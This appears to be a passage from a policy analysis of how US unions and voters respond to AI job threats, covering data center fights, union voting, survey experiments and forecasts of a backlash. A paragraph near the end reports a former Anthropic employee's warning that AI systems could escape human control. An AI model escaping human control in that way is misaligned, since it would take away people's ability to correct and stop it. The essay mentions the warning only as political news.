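These unions have campaigned against bans on new data centers. In May, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) asked its members to press Congress not to ban them. In September, it and four other unions joined OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) describes the alliance as a multimillion-dollar coalition. The alliance offers to work with state and local officials on standards for data centers and hopes in return to head off moratoriums. It plans to have union members make its case to officials in seven states, starting with campaigns in places such as Texas, Georgia and Ohio.

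The alliance's own poll in Ohio found that 67% of respondents had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18% a favorable one. Opinion reversed when the question added pledges to keep electricity cheap, create jobs and generate tax revenue. The AI Policy Institute's poll showed the same pattern, though its conditions were mostly economic.

AFL-CIO leaders have tried to hold both groups of members together. At the federation's convention in June 2026, they demanded significant AI regulation and attacked "bossware", software employers use to monitor staff. The unions easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people. But Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, and other leaders rejected the data center moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Axios, *Unions prepare for battle over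 AI in 2028 elections*, 2026). Liz Shuler, the federation's president, still opposed a moratorium in October, saying "Data centers will be built" (Stanciuc, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, 2026). By then the AFL-CIO was writing its own AI bill.

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez plan would pause all new data center construction nationwide until AI safeguards are in place. Companies need data centers to train larger models, so the plan is the closest thing to a limit on AI development that the federation's leaders have had to take a position on. A pause would immediately take jobs from the building trades, which lose nothing by backing workplace rules.

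The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want tighter restrictions. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reported that their president, Sean O'Brien, is campaigning to keep robotaxis and self-driving trucks off the road unless a human "safety operator" is on board. Even this rule would protect drivers' jobs by limiting how companies use AI, without preventing anyone from building a more capable system. Arthur Wheaton, a labor specialist at Cornell, told Bomey that "there is no single voice for labor".

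Groups that want limits on AI development have found some common ground with unions by supporting the unions' priorities. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute helped lead a coalition that wrote to Congress in spring 2026 about employers' growing use of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, signed the letter after it was sent, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*.

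### Whether union members vote together

Candidates have more reason to fear union members if they vote in large numbers and vote alike. *The Varied Voice of Labor* (Hertel-Fernandez, Kiefel and Yan 2025), a Harvard study, provides the best recent evidence. It avoided the small-sample problem by having YouGov interview 1,634 union members and 1,366 non-union workers early in 2025. Among members, 7.9% said they had not voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with 12.2% of non-union workers. Members were also more likely to have voted for Kamala Harris (56% against 48%).

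Both differences are larger than chance would usually produce. But the reported turnout of around 90% is well above the real level in 2024, probably because some people say they voted when they didn't and because people who join survey panels follow politics more than most. The study also couldn't test whether unions caused the differences. The lead for Harris came from members with a college education, while members without one were less likely than comparable non-union workers to have voted for her.

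Members of different unions voted very differently. Harris won 33% of Teamsters and 77% of members of the National Education Association, a teachers' union.

| Union | Members surveyed | Voted for Harris | Voted for Trump | Got no political request from their local union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Education Association | 157 | 77.5% | 14.9% | 39.8% |
| American Federation of Teachers | 98 | 75.2% | 14.1% | 44.4% |
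| Communications Workers | 56 | 65.8% | 23.3% | 44.1% |
| Service Employees | 194 | 57.3% | 27.4% | 43.8% |
| State, County and Municipal Employees | 125 | 52.1% | 31.9% | 57.6% |
| Food and Commercial Workers | 56 | 49.0% | 39.0% | 81.1% |
| Teamsters | 72 | 32.9% | 49.4% | 67.8% |

The Teamsters' figure comes from 72 people and has a margin of error of about 12 points, but the 45-point gap between the Teamsters and the teachers is far too large to be chance. None of the seven is a building trades union, so the table doesn't show how the members who gain most from data centers voted.

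Many unions do little to organise their members' votes. In 2024, 56% of members got no political request from their local union, such as to attend an event, share information or contact an official. Only 8% of construction union members recalled being asked to contact a federal official, as the IBEW asked its members to do in its campaign against data center bans. Only 12% of all members named their union as their most trusted source of information about the economy. A union that wanted to persuade members that AI threatens their jobs would start with little of their attention.

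Members in the study also gave their views on the Biden administration's labor policies, and their answers suggest which AI policies might unite them. Members in construction, manufacturing and education all tended to support stronger enforcement of wage and safety laws, although some had little to gain from it directly. They disagreed more about policies that moved jobs between industries. Construction members were the most supportive of infrastructure spending, while clean energy investment was most controversial among manufacturing members, some of whom could lose work to it. Rules on using AI to monitor and fire workers would, like stronger enforcement, protect workers in every industry. A halt to data centers would take work from one group of members for the possible benefit of others, as clean energy investment could.

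## Whether job worry turns into political demand

Unions and candidates can use job worry only if it changes what people want from government or what they will do to get it. People who worry more about their jobs are also more pessimistic about AI. In the Economist poll of May 9–11, 2026, YouGov asked adults how worried they were about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depended on. Of those who were very worried, 74% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, compared with 48% of those who were somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those who weren't worried at all.

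These answers don't show that job worry makes people want limits on AI. Someone can be pessimistic about AI without wanting the government to restrain it. Attitudes to AI may also shape job worry, because someone who already dislikes AI is likely to give gloomy answers to both questions. Even if job worry caused the whole difference, most of the pessimism would remain without it. The share of adults who were pessimistic would fall from 51% to 35%, the share among people with no job worries.

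The differences by age are evidence against a simple link between job worry and political demand. Sixty percent of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about such jobs, compared with 51% of all adults. Yet 64% of adults under 30 said AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people 65 and older. Many young adults seem both worried and hopeful, since 45% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would bring economic gains for everyone. Fewer than a third of people 45 and older agreed.

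Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, found a closer connection between people's beliefs about jobs and the policies they choose. In November 2023 they asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how a company's use of generative AI would affect its profits, prices, products and workers. Respondents then picked up to three policies from a list of ten. About 38% held a set of views in which AI replaces workers and benefits only firms. These people were more likely to choose taxing and regulating AI than the one-third of respondents who expected AI to improve workers' skills. They were also more likely to choose cutting immigration, which has nothing to do with AI, and the Americans among them were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020.

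### Experiments on job threats and policy views

Experiments can distinguish cause from coincidence. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, so the groups are alike on average in age, party and everything else. If their answers afterward differ by more than chance would produce, the texts caused the difference.

General warnings about AI and jobs have had little effect on policy views. *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment that divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, each with a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts increased worry that technology would cause unemployment but did not change support for limiting automation, funding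 retraining or paying everyone a basic income.

A nearer date didn't generally increase worry either. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a release from Menon's university, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because readers found it more believable. The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, because if the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and chance could produce a gap of five or six points between two of them on a yes-or-no question.

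Part of the explanation may be that people don't apply general warnings to themselves. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, gave 2,977 Americans a newspaper-style story about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workforce. One version gave no reason for the layoffs, while the others said machines would take over part of the production. Readers who learned about the machines worried more about American jobs in general but no more about their own occupation. On average, they were no more supportive of helping displaced workers or of taxing and regulating firms, and they were more likely to think that firms were justified in automating. Every version described layoffs, so the experiment measured only the reaction to automation as their cause, not any sympathy that the layoffs themselves aroused.

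Information about a worker's own occupation has had larger effects. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 Americans in the labor force how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. They then told some respondents the average answer that people in the same occupation had given in 2020. These averages were workers' guesses rather than scientific forecasts, but they were bad news for anyone who had guessed lower.

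Learning that the risk to their jobs was 50 to 100 percentage points higher than they had thought led workers to want an income tax rate about four points higher and a basic income roughly twice as large. Surprises that large must have been uncommon, since only people in high-risk occupations who felt almost safe could have had one. Workers who received bad news also said they were more likely to join a union, but they were no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

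In an unpublished experiment, Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig (2025) showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for traditional redistribution, according to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). Its summary of the experiment doesn't give the size or direction of the effect, though an increase is the natural reading.

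If so, the videos made workers want to restrain the technology, while Golin and Rauh's figures made them want compensation. One possible reason is that workers think about the income they might lose when they see a percentage, but about the machine when they watch a video.

News about a person's own type of work doesn't always have a strong effect on their support for regulation. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) showed people information about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar jobs. They expected support for regulation to rise most among people whose type of job the information covered. The average response was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the information about AI. Those who knew less may not have seen how it applied to their own work.

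A small average effect can also hide opposite shifts among different groups. In early 2019, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 American and German workers for *The End of Work Feels Near* (2024) and told some of them about research finding that robots had not reduced total employment. The information made them less worried about unemployment. Workers who were already optimistic about technology then wanted less government intervention, but those with neutral views wanted somewhat more, and pessimists' policy views didn't change.

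A threat to people's own work thus seems to change their policy views more than a national forecast does. But these experiments mostly covered taxes, payments, retraining and limits on automation. Of the policies they covered, "AI regulation" comes closest to a limit on AI development, though a worker who supports it may be thinking only of how employers use AI.

### How many people sign

In October and early November 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, giving them a chance to act as well as state their opinions. Some read no message, and the rest read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity and promised to promote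 AI and automation. The balanced statement combined both sets of predictions and promises.

Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They could also sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements. Among people who had read no message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows the change each message produced, in percentage points.

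| Message | Wanted intervention, all countries | Wanted intervention, US | Willing to sign, all countries | Willing to sign, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −5.7 | −3.0 | −5.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +2.8 (could be chance) | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +6.3 | +0.8 (could be chance) | +2.4 (could be chance) |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, fits the results for the optimistic and balanced messages. Campaigners for limits on AI would use a message closer to the pessimistic one, which made people want more from politicians but didn't measurably change their willingness to sign.

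This result seems to conflict with Menon and Zhang's, because a general warning did change what people wanted. The difference is probably partly due to the questions asked. Menon and Zhang asked about particular policies, whereas the 6.7-point rise was in support for politicians doing something. When Battiston and colleagues asked about regulation, redistribution and education, support rose by similar small amounts after every message, even the optimistic one. The pessimistic statement also came with a politician's promise to act, which may have made intervention seem more natural. Personal fear can't explain the difference, since the messages did not make respondents think their own jobs were at greater risk.

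Across all groups, about 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% of the sample did so on Change.org. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Only about 1% of the sample therefore signed the pessimistic petition, which was devoted to protecting workers.

The drop from 43% to 3% is partly because signing was inconvenient. The polling company would not allow a link to Change.org next to the question, so respondents had to finish the survey before they could open the site and sign in public. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the whole US population would mean 6.8 million signatures. To reach that number, a campaign would have to personally invite every American to sign after several minutes of questions on the subject, which no campaign could arrange. The researchers couldn't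 match signatures to messages, so they don't know whether the pessimistic statement led more people to sign.

When the team surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy views. Half of these respondents said they had been or would be politically active on the topic, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues.

Other experiments suggest that a threat to jobs may make people withdraw from politics. Golin and Rauh found that bad news about automation lowered workers' intention to vote in the next presidential election but raised their intention to join a union. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) gave about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States a scenario in which AI either replaced workers or created jobs. Those who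 read about replacement reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI's development.

The two scenarios were opposites, so the prospect of new jobs could have caused the gap by encouraging people. Battiston and colleagues did include a group that read nothing, and people who read their pessimistic message were not significantly less likely to sign than that group.

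Workers who think politics is closed to them may still become discouraged. *What is Work For* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to see the system as "rigged", although the survey can't show which belief came first. As a remedy, Granulo proposed telling people that AI's future isn't fixed and that democratic choices can shape it, in a release from his university, LMU Munich, titled *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026).

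### What candidates could gain

Voting takes little extra effort for someone who already votes, so job worry might matter more in elections than in petitions. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) studied support for candidates who promise to protect workers from technological change. According to Battiston and colleagues, such promises won less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring (companies moving work abroad).

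Heinrich and Witko, in *Technology threats to employment, issues and candidate and party preferences*, also found little advantage for American candidates who prioritized jobs or the economy. This held regardless of how aware voters were of the threat automation posed to their own jobs. The Democrats' reputation for supporting workers won them little extra support among people more exposed to automation.

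Ladreit's finding that people consider firms justified in automating suggests one reason. Voters can blame a foreign competitor when a factory moves abroad, but they may see buying machines as ordinary business. Consumers may also gain from automation. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians to judge scenarios that combined different changes in jobs and prices. Respondents were at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs. A candidate who promised to save jobs by restricting AI could therefore lose support if opponents persuaded voters that prices would rise.

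Support for workplace AI rules also depends on whether job losses come with higher profits or new jobs. In *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) report on a 2024–2025 survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, including the United States. Demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs.

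Surprisingly, respondents seem to have objected more to losses from which nobody gained than to layoffs from which firms profited. People on the left wanted stricter rules, but the employment scenario changed preferences across the political spectrum, including among supporters of the radical right. If voters judge real layoffs the same way, companies could weaken their support for workplace rules by persuading them that new jobs will follow.

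### Whether a backlash is waiting for job losses

People in these experiments mostly reacted to descriptions of job losses, and real losses might provoke a much stronger response. In May 2026 the political economist Andy Hall argued that voters were anxious about AI but had not yet turned against it politically. His paper *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) defines a backlash as concrete demands for punitive policies. He predicts that one will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI.

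Hall argues that no backlash had begun, partly because AI ranked low among voters' issues and state bills were modest. Most bills on AI and labor dealt with monitoring workers or with automated decisions such as hiring and firing, and none proposed radical measures against mass displacement. Hall expects the effects of job losses to spread well beyond those who lose their jobs, because people judge the economy partly by what happens to neighbors, relatives and others like themselves.

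Hall calls the two-point threshold arbitrary. It is based on estimates that each extra point of unemployment costs the president's party about one point of the vote, so a two-point rise could have changed the result of the 2024 election. Those estimates come from periods when output and employment usually fell together, but AI might eliminate jobs while the economy grows. They also measure how voters punish a president, and voters could remove the party in power over unemployment without asking for any limit on AI.

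Even widespread job losses might not lead people to blame AI. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues note that earlier automation displaced many workers, yet populist parties directed the anger at trade, offshoring and migration. Ladreit's experiment showed that the perceived cause of layoffs can affect which policies people support. When a story about layoffs gave no reason for them, people who said that robots or foreign competition had displaced them in the past were more likely than others to support tariffs and immigration limits. That difference disappeared when the story gave automation as the reason.

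Borwein, Magistro and colleagues think AI may be easier to turn into a political issue than earlier machines were, because it threatens more highly educated workers and because parties have seen what the backlash against trade achieved.

The best case against Hall is that demands for tough policies began before unemployment rose. By June 2026, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had introduced their bill for a national moratorium on data centers, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a new tax in response to AI. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reported that 69% of American workers in one poll supported taxing large companies that replace workers with AI and using the money for an unemployment fund. This was the least popular policy in the poll. Hall anticipated part of this objection, arguing that opposition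 to data centers might be more about unwanted local construction than about AI, but it is harder to explain support for the tax that way.

In September, fears about safety shifted the pressure to AI development itself. Sacchi and Buzzelli trace the change to Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI systems could escape human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on companies to pace development of the most advanced systems, and the heads of rival companies called for stronger safeguards. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, ordered officials to draft proposals that could include a "kill switch".

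Company executives and politicians led this turn, and President Trump rejected new restrictions, so it wasn't the popular revolt Hall has in mind. But it shows that limits on AI development can reach the political agenda without mass unemployment. The backlash Hall predicts might also focus on policies other than development limits. He expects voters to demand bans on using AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and much heavier taxes. Of the measures he lists, only intervention against the largest AI companies would directly affect developers, and he doesn't say it would limit what they build.
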